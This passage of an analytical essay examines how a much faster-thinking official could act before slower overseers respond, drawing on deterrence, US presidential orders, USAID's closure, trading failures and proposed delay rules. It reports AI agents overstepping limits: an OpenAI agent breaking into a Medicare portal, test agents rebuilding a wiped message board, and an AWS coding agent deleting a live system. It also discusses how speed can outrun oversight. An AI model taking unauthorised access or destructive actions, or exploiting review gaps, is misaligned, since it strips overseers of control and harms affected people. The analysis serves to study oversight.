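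Their best evidence for the second argument is from Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there, and declined after Kim said there might be 20,000. By September most had left, and the North Koreans estimated that 500 to 2,400 remained. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, telling Kim that "Southerners and Americans should not have time to come to their senses."

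The tripwire failed to deter an attack even though the United States did intervene. Stalin was betting that the intervention would come too late. A committee could have the same problem if it guaranteed an emergency meeting after any large contract, because an official that expected to finish within four hours would have little reason to fear a meeting in six.

Other things besides the troop withdrawal changed between 1949 and 1950. Reiter and Poast acknowledge that Stalin also saw political advantages in a war, and they don't claim that the withdrawal was enough to cause one. Some historians emphasise a speech in January 1950 in which Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, seemed to leave South Korea outside America's defensive line. Reiter and Poast reply that Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a "smokescreen". Their case about the German invasion of Belgium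 in 1914 is weaker. They argue that a large British force stationed there beforehand would have deterred Germany, but we can't test that claim because Britain hadn't sent one.

They also reinterpret Schelling's example. Documents from Eastern archives suggest that Soviet leaders never planned to invade West Berlin, in which case the garrison had no attack to deter.

Altman and his critics are partly discussing different acts. North Korea was trying to conquer an entire state, which Altman would classify as brute force, while he recommends tripwires mainly against limited seizures by states that want to avoid war. Both arguments could therefore be right, since a small garrison may protect an island from a state that wants no fighting but be useless against one that has planned for a short war.

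### How much support does a tripwire add?

Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the effect of a tripwire on public opinion. In Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018), they describe an online experiment with 1,200 participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. Musgrave and Ward randomly varied 15 details, including the number of American troops in the victim's territory, and measured how each affected support for American intervention.

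| Detail in the scenario | Compared with | Change in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops present | No US troops | About +3 |
| Tens of thousands of US troops present | No US troops | About +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | About +5 |
| Even odds of success | Almost certain success | About −6 |
| Success unlikely | Almost certain success | About −15 |
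| Several thousand US casualties expected | Several hundred | About −8 |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | About −17 |

The last four rows correspond to p and C in the acceptance rule, the chance that reversal works and its cost. Both had a much larger effect than the troops did. An attacker who consolidated fast enough to turn an almost certain recovery into an unlikely one would reduce support by about five times as much as the tripwire had raised it. The experiment is therefore some evidence for the model's assumption that people weigh the prospects of reversal, though it measured opinions about an imaginary war rather than a government's decision.

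Its scenarios also left out the event that is supposed to trigger escalation, an attack on the American troops. Musgrave and Ward addressed this with two further experiments in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). Attacks on American forces raised support for escalation only modestly, and the pattern fitted a desire for revenge better than concern for reputation.

Signing a contract kills no one, so a committee would feel even less of that desire. A tripwire for an official would have to rely on a rule that requires the committee to respond, whatever its members feel.

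### Language models facing a deadline

In Payne's crisis simulation, three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time in each turn, choosing from options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline.

GPT-5.2 won more often and escalated further under a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight deadline games. Its typical peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of a strategic nuclear strike. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn, after its opponent had come to expect restraint. Claude did worse under a deadline, falling from six wins in six open-ended games to two in six.

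If the deadline had made no difference to GPT-5.2, all six of its wins would have fallen in the deadline games about 3% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence because it was calculated for one of the more striking results from three models. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. Language models' decisions can also be unstable in such settings. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions.

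The deadline in these games limited the number of moves left, but the models could still reason at length before each one. The study is therefore about how an actor behaves when its opportunity is about to end, as the official's is before a committee meeting. The official might sign a contract on Sunday night that it would otherwise have left open, because the members could forbid it on Monday. Language models' behavior is only weak evidence of whether a copy of a human mind would do this.

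### Giving one side more time to think

No participant in these games and surveys faced an opponent who thought ninety times faster. A tabletop game could imitate such an opponent by pausing the game clock while one team keeps working. At k = 90, the team playing the official would need 180 hours of working time to represent the six hours before an emergency meeting, so a single run would take four and a half weeks of full-time play.

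At k = 5 the same team would need only ten hours. Organisers could play that version repeatedly, alongside games in which the official's team had no extra time, and count how often the faster team fixed an outcome that the slower one couldn't. This would test the effect of thinking speed directly, because the powers, rules and bank processing times would be the same in both versions. But the players on the committee would know that something was about to happen, so they would probably watch the accounts more closely than real members normally do.

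## Human officials who act before courts and legislatures can

An American president resembles the emulated official more than an invading army does. The president has lawful authority to act, and members of Congress and judges usually check him after he has acted. But presidents think at ordinary human speed (k = 1), so their record shows how much trouble slow review can cause even without a speed-up.

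### The president moves first

Moe and Howell (1999), in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, ask how presidents can make law by issuing orders when the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress. They treat the Constitution as an incomplete contract because it grants the president "executive power" without defining it, which leaves the branches to work out the limits in practice. A president can act in a grey area immediately and without notice, presenting the other branches with a fait accompli that stands if they don't respond.

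It is much harder for Congress to reverse a president's order than to refuse permission beforehand. A bill to reverse it has to get through committees and both houses and then survive a veto, and the president's allies can stop it at any of these steps. Moe and Howell cite a finding that Congress overrides only about 7% of vetoes. If a bill had to clear eight hurdles, with an independent 80% chance at each, it would pass about 17% of the time. Members also have little reason to defend Congress's powers as such, because their voters care more about what an order does than about who had the right to issue it.

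A simple model in the paper shows how far a president can move policy alone. Suppose policies lie on a scale from 0 to 100 and current policy is at 20. The typical member of Congress wants 40, the president wants 90, and the member whose vote decides whether a veto stands wants 60. If only Congress can make law, it passes 40, and the president signs because he prefers 40 to 20. If he can act alone, he moves policy to 60 and vetoes any attempt to move it back. If he instead moves it to 90 and vetoes a bill that sets it at 40, the deciding member will help override him because 40 is closer to what she wants. Like a state using salami tactics, the president does best by taking only part of what he wants.

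Congress's strongest check on the president is its control over spending. An order that needs new funds can succeed only if Congress appropriates the money, so delay works against the president. An order that stops spending avoids this check because it needs no new funds.

Moe and Howell expect judges to side with presidents more often than not, because presidents appoint judges and courts depend on the executive to carry out their rulings.

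The committee is in a stronger position than Congress because it can suspend the official by a single vote, which the official can't veto. In this theory, much of the president's advantage comes from his power to block a response, and thinking faster wouldn't give the official that power.

Overseers may also concede before an official acts. The Journal of Politics Blog's *Why doesn´t Congress preempt the president´s unilateral policies?* describes how Congress gave Franklin Roosevelt power over farm prices in 1942 because members knew he would pursue it anyway. A committee might approve a contract on Monday because it expected the official to sign it on Tuesday with or without approval.

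### How often others undo an order

Presidents have usually won court challenges to their executive orders. A 2003 study by Howell, summarised in Thunberg's *Judging the Margins* (2015), found that presidents tended to win in the lower courts and that only the Supreme Court noticeably constrained them. Thunberg adds that judges often leave an order standing but narrow what officials can do under it.

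Congress seems to be a weak constraint too. Grossmann (2023), in *Do presidents have the power to act alone?*, interviews the political scientist Jon Rogowski, who has data on about 34,000 presidential directives from 1946 to 2020 and estimates that a fifth of them were significant. When the opposing party controls Congress, presidents don't issue fewer directives, but they use memoranda more, which attract less attention than executive orders.

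These findings have the same selection problem as the record of land grabs. Presidents can avoid issuing orders that others would overturn, and those orders never appear in a count of reversals. Christenson and Kriner argue in *The Myth of the Imperial Presidency* that much of the constraint on presidents comes from public opinion, because an unpopular president expects a political backlash and holds back.

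Donald Trump's second term is an example of a president holding back less. *Executive (Dis)Order* (2026), an analysis by the advocacy group States United, counts 292 executive orders between 20 January 2025 and 22 October 2026. At least 34 of them, about 12%, had been challenged in federal court.

Two of Trump's best-known court defeats had very different practical effects. The Supreme Court struck down his order on birthright citizenship in June 2026, about 17 months after he signed it, but lower courts had blocked it early on, so there was little to undo. His emergency tariffs stayed in force during the appeals until the Supreme Court ruled against them in February 2026. He then imposed a new tariff under a different law. The trade court struck it down in May, and he replaced it with tariffs on 60 trading partners under another section of the same law. By October, 25 states were challenging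 those too.

The next president is often best placed to reverse a president's order. Rogowski notes that new presidents now spend much of their first week revoking their predecessors' directives. This check would not work against an emulated official that never left office.

### The case for acting quickly

Alexander Hamilton made the classic case for a fast executive in *Federalist 70*, a March 1788 essay supporting the proposed Constitution. He thought the executive needed "energy" to repel foreign attacks, administer the laws steadily and protect liberty from ambitious factions. He argued that one person would generally act with more decision, secrecy and "dispatch" than a group.

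Hamilton wanted a large legislature as well, because he thought it better suited to deliberation. It would make the laws slowly, and a single executive would carry them out quickly. He also argued that the public could watch one person more closely than a council whose members might blame each other. That argument is weaker for an emulated official at k = 90, because the committee could be many decisions behind.

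*Energy versus Safety* formally models part of this argument. When an executive and a legislature must agree, voters see only the outcome and can't tell which side caused a deadlock. If the executive can act alone, voters learn more about what each politician wants, which helps them choose at the next election. An election can replace the executive but may come too late to reverse what he did.

Emergencies provide the strongest argument for speed. If a dam is about to fail, a committee that takes six hours to convene may meet too late to prevent the flood. Here the disaster would produce the irreversible outcome, and the official's act could prevent it. Moe and Howell list speed, flexibility and secrecy among the reasons legislators sometimes give presidents broad powers.

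Taking such powers back can be difficult. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's consent. In 1983 the Supreme Court invalidated that arrangement, so Congress now needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. In 2019 Congress voted to end an emergency President Trump had declared but couldn't override his veto.

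### How courts try to keep a question open

A court that needs two years to decide a case can still act in the first week by issuing a preliminary injunction, an order that usually keeps things as they are until the judge rules. American judges generally ask four questions:

- Will the challenger suffer irreparable harm without the order?
- Would the order do more harm to the other side than its absence would do to the challenger?
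- Is the challenger likely to win the case?
- Would the order damage the public interest?

The first question matters most for a fait accompli, and the answer can depend on what a court counts as irreparable, as it did in a dispute over an island in Maine. The state wanted to build a cargo terminal on Sears Island, an uninhabited 940-acre island. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that the official study of the project was inadequate, in part because it put the land to be cleared at 50 acres, while later information put it at 124. A federal judge refused to halt the work because the state could remove the causeway to the island and restore the habitat if it lost the case.

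The appeals court disagreed. Breyer (1989), in *Sierra Club v. Marsh*, wrote that officials and businesses start making plans as soon as someone approves a project. He quoted an earlier ruling that called each such step a link in a "chain of bureaucratic commitment". Even if workers could remove the causeway, officials would be less willing to abandon a nearly finished terminal than one they had barely begun. The lower court therefore had to treat this growing commitment as a possible irreparable harm. Two months later it halted the project, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989).

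The first judge asked only whether reversal would still be possible. In terms of the acceptance rule, Breyer also considered how p would fall and C would rise while the case continued.

His reasoning is limited because it rests on an environmental law meant to make officials consider the consequences before they decide, and many other laws don't have that aim. The Supreme Court had also ruled in 1987 that judges can't presume irreparable harm just because an agency failed to study environmental effects properly.

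Courts may also refuse to hear a challenge because it comes too late. A case becomes moot when a ruling could no longer make a practical difference to the parties. In a dispute over where to dump dredged material, the Justice Department argued in a brief that an appeal would become moot within months because the agency was about to replace the contested decision with a new one. American courts make an exception for acts that end too quickly for anyone to litigate and are likely to happen again. A ruling under this exception may restrain the official next time, but it doesn't undo the first act.

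A challenge can also come too early. According to States United, 23 states won an order in June 2026 blocking parts of Trump's plan for new rules on mail ballots. The Supreme Court lifted the order on 24 August because the states had sued before the government implemented the plan. By then the Postal Service had issued the rule, so the states sued again and won a new order blocking it in time for the November elections. If an emulated official at k = 90 implemented a plan in one afternoon, challengers might have only a few hours between suing too early and suing too late.

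Merger law deals with the problem by making the parties wait. Since 1976, companies planning a large merger in the United States have had to notify the government and wait, usually 30 days, before completing it. Regulators can extend the wait by asking for more information. Separating two firms is difficult once they have combined their staff, factories and customer lists, so the law gives regulators a chance to object beforehand. The waiting period applies automatically, without a challenger having to find out about the merger and persuade a judge to issue an injunction.

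### The dismantling of USAID

In 2025, the Trump administration closed most of the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), the government's main foreign aid agency, within a few months. Two unions that represented the agency's staff brought the main lawsuit, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*. Public Citizen, whose lawyers act for the challengers, describes the case's progress.

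| Date | Administration | Challengers and courts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump orders a pause in foreign aid | |
| 6–7 February | Prepares to put thousands of staff on leave and recall those abroad | The unions sue, and a day later Judge Carl Nichols partly blocks the plan |
| 21 February | Becomes free to proceed, and then dismisses most of the staff | Nichols refuses a longer injunction and lifts his order |
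| March | Cancels thousands of grants | In a separate lawsuit, Judge Theodore Chuang finds that the closure probably violates the Constitution and orders a halt |
| 28 March | Tells Congress it will cut most programmes and move the rest to the State Department | An appeals court suspends Chuang's order |
| 25 July | | Nichols dismisses the unions' case |
| August | | The unions appeal, and in another case an appeals court rules against aid groups seeking withheld funds |
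| 23 April 2026 | | Appeals judges hear the unions' case |

The challengers argue that a president can't abolish an agency that Congress established by law. Their other main arguments are that the closure breached the president's duty to "take care" that officials carry out the laws, and that it was "arbitrary and capricious", a legal term for a decision without adequate reasons. These arguments appear in the outline of a brief by Democracy Forward (2025), which also represents the challengers.

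The administration won mostly on other questions. In February, Nichols reasoned that the agency was "still standing" and that money could compensate the staff for any harm, according to JURIST's *US federal judge declines to block Trump overhaul of USAID* (2025). In July he ruled that his court had no jurisdiction. Devex's *Judge dismisses lawsuits challenging Trump’s USAID dismantling* explains that he saw the staff's injuries as employment disputes, which Congress had assigned to special review bodies.

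Chuang's order lasted ten days. The case concerned Elon Musk, who led the administration's cost-cutting effort and had boasted of feeding USAID "into the wood chipper". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the appeals court didn't accept the boast as proof that Musk was giving the orders, and found that government officials had approved the cuts.

The aid groups won an order against the funding freeze in February, and the Supreme Court declined to lift it. But in August, Good Morning America reports, an appeals court ruled that the groups "lack a cause of action", meaning the law gave them no right to bring those claims.

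By late 2026 courts had still not finally decided whether the president could close USAID. Law360's *American Federation of Government Employees, et al v. Donald Trump, et al* reports that one appeals judge called Nichols's ruling "unconventional" at the April hearing, and Public Citizen lists the appeal as pending. In December, Bouscaren's *Federal court blocks Trump administration's posting of unredacted 'USAID files'* (2026) still described the agency as dismantled. Former contractors may at least recover money, because a judge has let their claims for breach of contract continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *USAID Contractors Can Proceed With DOGE Terminations Lawsuit* (2026).

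According to Techdirt, the administration later restored some of the funding and staff it had cut across the government, but not a USAID grant for monitoring screwworm, a fly whose larvae infest livestock. In June 2026 the fly reached south Texas for the first time in decades. Monitoring might not have kept it out, but a court can't now bring back any warnings the programme might have given.

### Two deadlines

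Slow courts only partly explain the outcome. Judge Nichols blocked part of the plan one day after the unions sued and 18 days after Trump's order, then lifted the block while most of the agency still existed. But the unions' appeal wasn't heard until 441 days after they sued, long after most of the staff had gone.

Several smaller agencies fared differently. Early in *Rhode Island v. Trump*, a judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island blocked an order to cut them, and an appeals court left the block in place. The laws and claims differed between the cases, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the early rulings. But it fits Breyer's view that a court can influence an outcome far more easily before officials have committed themselves to it.

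An official therefore faces two values of T, a short one for a temporary order and a much longer one for a final judgment. The administration acted before the final judgment at k = 1, so an emulated official wouldn't need its speed for that. Speed would help it most in acting before a temporary order. The first temporary order came after 18 days, which would be about four and a half subjective years for an official at k = 90.

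Suppose closing the agency properly meant spending half an hour on each of 5,000 grants. One ordinary official would need 2,500 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. An emulated official running at k = 90 and working eight of every 24 subjective hours would finish in about three and a half days, before the unions had sued. A large staff or a blanket cancellation could also save time, but a blanket cancellation is easier to attack as arbitrary. Rogowski suggests that Trump's first-term orders ran into trouble partly because officials hadn't vetted them properly. A fast official could give careful reasons for every cancellation, which might make its decisions harder for judges to overturn.

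### Subordinates who can refuse

Presidents rely on other officials even when they act "unilaterally". A Cato Institute review of Andrew Rudalevige's book *By Executive Order* cites his finding that agencies outside the president's office write 44 to 49 percent of executive orders almost entirely by themselves. Anyone who works on a draft might object to it, delay it or leak it, which could give challengers time to prepare.

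An official's refusal to carry out an order doesn't always stop it. On 20 October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, but the next official in line dismissed Cox that evening. A judge later ruled the dismissal illegal, but Cox didn't return. The refusals helped alert the public, whose outcry led the administration to appoint a new prosecutor within two weeks.

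USAID's own staff were the first to raise the alarm. Their unions sued 17 days after Trump's order, and the judge acted the next day. If copies of the official had held those jobs, they would probably have kept quiet.

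## Machines that act faster than their supervisors

The officials and judges in the USAID case all thought at ordinary human speed. Share-trading computers can place thousands of orders in the time a supervisor takes to read one. Regulators have reconstructed two of the worst failures of these computers in enough detail to show what the people in charge saw and when.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

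On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged for a few minutes and then recovered most of their losses. Shortly before, an investment fund had started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

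Most of the times given below come from *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the trade publication FOW's summary of the official report.

| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:45 | It has sold about 35,000 contracts |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's computers pause E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price begins to recover |
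| 2:47:54 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade for one cent |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |
| About 4:00 | Exchange officials agree which trades to cancel |

In the thirteen minutes before the pause, long-term investors sold about 80,000 contracts and bought 50,000. In the last fifteen seconds or so, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, while their overall holdings hardly changed.

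During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them (IFM, 2011). Five seconds was long enough to interrupt the chain of sales and let new buyers come in, though far too short for anyone to find the cause.

The pause covered only the futures. According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, the New York Stock Exchange separately slowed trading in several companies' shares. Orders for those shares then went to other exchanges, which may have had fewer buyers, and some prices kept falling while the futures rose. More than two minutes after the futures had started to recover, Accenture's shares fell to one cent.

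People then reversed much of the damage by agreeing to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices 60% or more away from the last price before that period. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported that this affected 286 securities. The rule was crude. If a share had last traded at $40 before 2:40, the exchanges cancelled a sale at $15 but let one at $17 stand. But for the trades it covered, reversal was certain and easy, because the exchanges had complete records and the authority to cancel.

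Explaining the crash took much longer. The CFTC and SEC's first account, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), came out after twelve days. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the main findings to 30 September and the recommendations to the following February. In 2015, nearly five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged a London trader with contributing to it through deceptive orders. If the exchanges had waited for an explanation before cancelling any trades, the sellers would have spent months not knowing whether their trades stood.

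### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how one morning's trading cost the firm more than $460 million.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code had originally counted the shares bought for each order and stopped when the order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the rest. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on the old code. On the eighth server, the switch still turned on the old code, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the original ones.

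Knight had a warning before the market opened on 1 August. Starting at 8:01, an internal system emailed a group of staff 97 error messages that named the old code. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After trading began at 9:30, the fault turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

Senior staff noticed a problem at the opening, when large positions began building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise automatic alerts, and the account held positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new ones came from. Technicians looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old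 code on those servers too.

Knight's staff spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the problem. They needed no vote or court order to disconnect the system, but they had no procedure for deciding when to do it. If the losses had built up evenly, which is a simplification, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. The firm had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It corrected that system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way.

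The exchanges could undo little of the trading. Under rules adopted after the Flash Crash, they cancelled trades in only the six of the 154 stocks whose prices had moved by at least 30%. Knight merged with another firm the following year, and SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges.

Of the cases so far, this one best meets the earlier test for whether speed made the difference. A person making one trade every ten seconds would need 15 months without sleep to make 4 million, and Knight's staff would have stopped that person on the first morning. But nobody intended the result, and the software could not resist the people trying to stop it.

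### What circuit breakers catch

Stock exchanges' circuit breakers are usually triggered by price limits set in advance. Under current American rules, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, trading stops for the day. Other limits can pause trading in a single share.

A limit doesn't help if it measures the wrong quantity or is set too high. In the 2010 Flash Crash, the market fell by just under 10%, the lowest market-wide threshold at the time. Price alone would have been a poor way to detect Knight's trading, which the SEC found contributed substantially to price moves of more than 5% in only 75 of the 154 stocks. A limit on the firm's own positions would have worked far better, because at their average rate of growth, those positions passed the account's $2 million limit in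 less than a second. One of Knight's trading groups already had software that automatically stopped some strategies when they breached a limit, but the firm hadn't connected anything similar to this account.

Later trading halts had other problems. On 24 August 2015, a sharp fall at the opening triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in individual shares and funds. Traders value a fund by the shares it owns, so pauses in some securities made others harder to price. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had closed the market twice. The second closure came after less than half an hour of trading. A common explanation is that investors hurried to sell before the breaker could lock them in. An emulated official nearing a spending limit might similarly hurry to sign contracts before the limit stopped it.

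The American circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The halts were orderly. A pause gives people time to think, but it doesn't remove their reasons to sell. On 12 March, prices kept falling after trading resumed, and the S&P 500 closed down 9.5%.

A halt also gives the sped-up official far more time to think than it gives the committee. At k = 90, a 15-minute halt lasts 22.5 subjective hours for the official. The committee would gain only if the halt kept the official from acting while the members caught up. That depends on whether limits authorised in advance cover the right acts. A spending limit, for instance, wouldn't prevent a change to the agency's rules that cost nothing.

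### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI later found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

The government heard about the breach twelve weeks later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timing from emails and messages tabled in parliament, which let readers distinguish slow detection from slow disclosure.

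| Stage | Calendar time | Subjective time at k = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, 12 August | Up to 54 days | Up to 13 years |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email, 10 September | At least 29 days | At least 7 years |
| Email to first reading by Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 35.5 hours | About 4 months |
| First reading to confirmation of the flaw, 15 September | About 4 days | About a year |

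OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August and may have known about it slightly earlier. Detection therefore took at most 54 of the 83 days before the email, and OpenAI knew about the incident for at least the remaining 29. It found the breach only by reviewing billions of past agent runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation and give the Australians a detailed account, and now accepts that it should have shared its early findings. OpenAI apologises for both the access and the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

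The delay continued after OpenAI disclosed the incident. It emailed an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later. The government's review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that official procedures worked for malicious hacking but weren't designed to identify this kind of incident, so officials were slow to consider its wider implications. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, including one to consider deadlines for reporting. As EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out, this didn't yet oblige companies to report anything.

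The agent's speed did not affect how long the breach stayed hidden. A human intruder who took a week would still have finished more than two months before the government knew. The case is evidence that oversight latency, T, can run to months when the people who find a problem aren't authorized to act on it.

OpenAI had signs of wider trouble before the breach. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how its engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from test agents in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. As with Knight's emails, the people who received the evidence didn't recognise it. When OpenAI wiped a message board that the agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting, whereas Knight's software never adapted to a correction in this way. A committee that cancels one of its official's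 contracts would therefore also have to check what the official did next.

Other failures are obvious at once but slow to repair. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) cites a December 2025 incident at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. A coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed the permissions staff had set rather than the agent. Either way, the agent could delete the system much faster than anyone could restore the service.

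### Twenty seconds for each target

A person may approve every act and still have little control over the result. In April 2024, citing six intelligence officers, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

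The army disputes this account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, denies that it is a list of approved targets, and says analysts must examine each target independently. Bloomberg reported in the same year that an American officer using the Maven targeting system could approve up to 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Without Maven, the officer could approve 30 an hour, or one every two minutes.

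If the +972 figures are right, checking all 37,000 names at about 20 seconds each would take one officer about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours, more than nine years of full-time work.

Twenty seconds could be enough if other analysts had already examined the evidence properly. But checking that a target is male can't show whether he is a civilian. Approval adds judgement only when the approver has information that might justify a refusal, and time to consider it. Suppose that ten of every 100 recommendations are wrong and an officer approves all 100. The same strikes would happen without the officer, up to 33 minutes sooner. How often approvers refuse, and whether they refuse the right cases, would therefore be better evidence of judgement than the number of approvals they sign. In a strike, the approval is also the last chance to correct a mistake before people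 are killed.

The agency could reach the same position without meaning to. If an official at k = 90 makes one decision per subjective day, three full-time reviewers can spend fifteen minutes on each and keep up. If it makes ten, the agency needs about 28 reviewers to spend the same time on each, and a single reviewer working eight hours a day would have 32 seconds per decision. Bollinger and colleagues suggest that as agents prove useful, people also review their work less critically and lose track of what they have done.

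### Authority is not enough

Under Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition, people have control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the act "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Meeting these conditions requires information, independence and time as well as authority.

The committee's first effective response must come before the outcome is fixed. In the notation used for the official, this means T must be less than E + W/k. A committee with no power to intervene has an infinite T, but one with full power can still have a large T. Knight's staff had the authority to intervene and could see the positions growing, yet they needed 45 minutes to respond effectively. Services Australia had the authority to close its own portal at any time but had no reason to until September.

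Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long anyone takes to check it. They also treat a power to stop a system as only a claim until somebody has used or tested it. Their argument is mainly conceptual. They compare some fifty older mechanisms, from referees to rocket launches, but don't test how much extra time would have changed the outcome in any of them. The Knight case provides more direct evidence on that question, because the order records what staff could see while the losses were still growing.

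Regulators have a similar problem with AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after its release, and that intermittent oversight doesn't equip regulators to intervene in what an agent is doing. A committee that meets on Mondays also provides only intermittent oversight.

A speed gap doesn't always mean that control has failed. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) discuss a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them, which is a broader version of Sandberg's control gap. They caution that existing safeguards may still leave an adequate margin as the gap widens. Trading computers are far faster than their supervisors, yet on most days nothing like the Knight failure happens.

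These cases show that a speed gap can disable review, but not that a fast mind would exploit one. Knight's software was faulty, the fund's selling program followed a badly chosen instruction, and OpenAI's agents were pursuing the tasks they had been set, without the usual safeguards of public models. None of these systems held an office or chose to act before its overseers could meet. An emulated official would understand the committee's purpose, which could make it either safer or more dangerous. An honest official that noticed its own error could stop and alert the members within seconds, which faulty code can't do. A dishonest one would avoid actions as conspicuous as Knight's 4 million unwanted trades.

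The record also omits some successes and some failures of supervision. Regulators investigated Knight because its failure was public and enormous. Nobody writes a report when software blocks a bad order in time, so the known cases overstate how often supervisors are too late. But the record would also omit an act that looked like ordinary business and that nobody later examined.

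## Safeguards that do not depend on fast overseers, and one that does

An agency can protect itself from a fast official without making its committee faster. It can make the official wait, limit what the official may do without asking, or decide beforehand how to respond to certain acts. Engineers could also cap k, although the agency would then lose the extra speed. The alternative is to appoint auditors who think as fast as the official.

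### Making the official wait

A delay rule requires the official to enter every irreversible act in a register and then wait before carrying it out. Like the waiting period for mergers, the rule applies automatically. The wait must be at least as long as the overseers need to detect the act, convene, decide and stop it.

Suppose an auditor reads the register at nine o'clock every weekday morning. If the official enters an act just after nine on Tuesday, nobody reads it for 24 hours, or for 72 if the day is Friday. The committee then takes six hours to convene and, say, another four to read the papers and vote. The bank needs another two hours to block a payment.

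| Step | Entered on Tuesday | Entered on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Convene | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Decide | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Stop | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Total | 36 hours | 84 hours |
| Subjective time at k = 90 | 135 days | 315 days |

The official chooses when to register an act and could do so on a Friday, so the wait must be at least 84 hours. If an auditor also worked at weekends, 36 hours would be enough. Either wait runs in calendar time, so the committee has the same time to respond whether k is 1 or 1,000.

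Waiting also helps with acquiescence, because C stays close to zero until the contract takes effect.

The rule fails if the official can bypass the register. The bank has to reject any irreversible payment that hasn't been in the register for long enough, and someone other than the official has to decide which acts count as irreversible. Someone also has to read the entries, which is where Knight Capital and Services Australia went wrong.

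### When requests outnumber reviews

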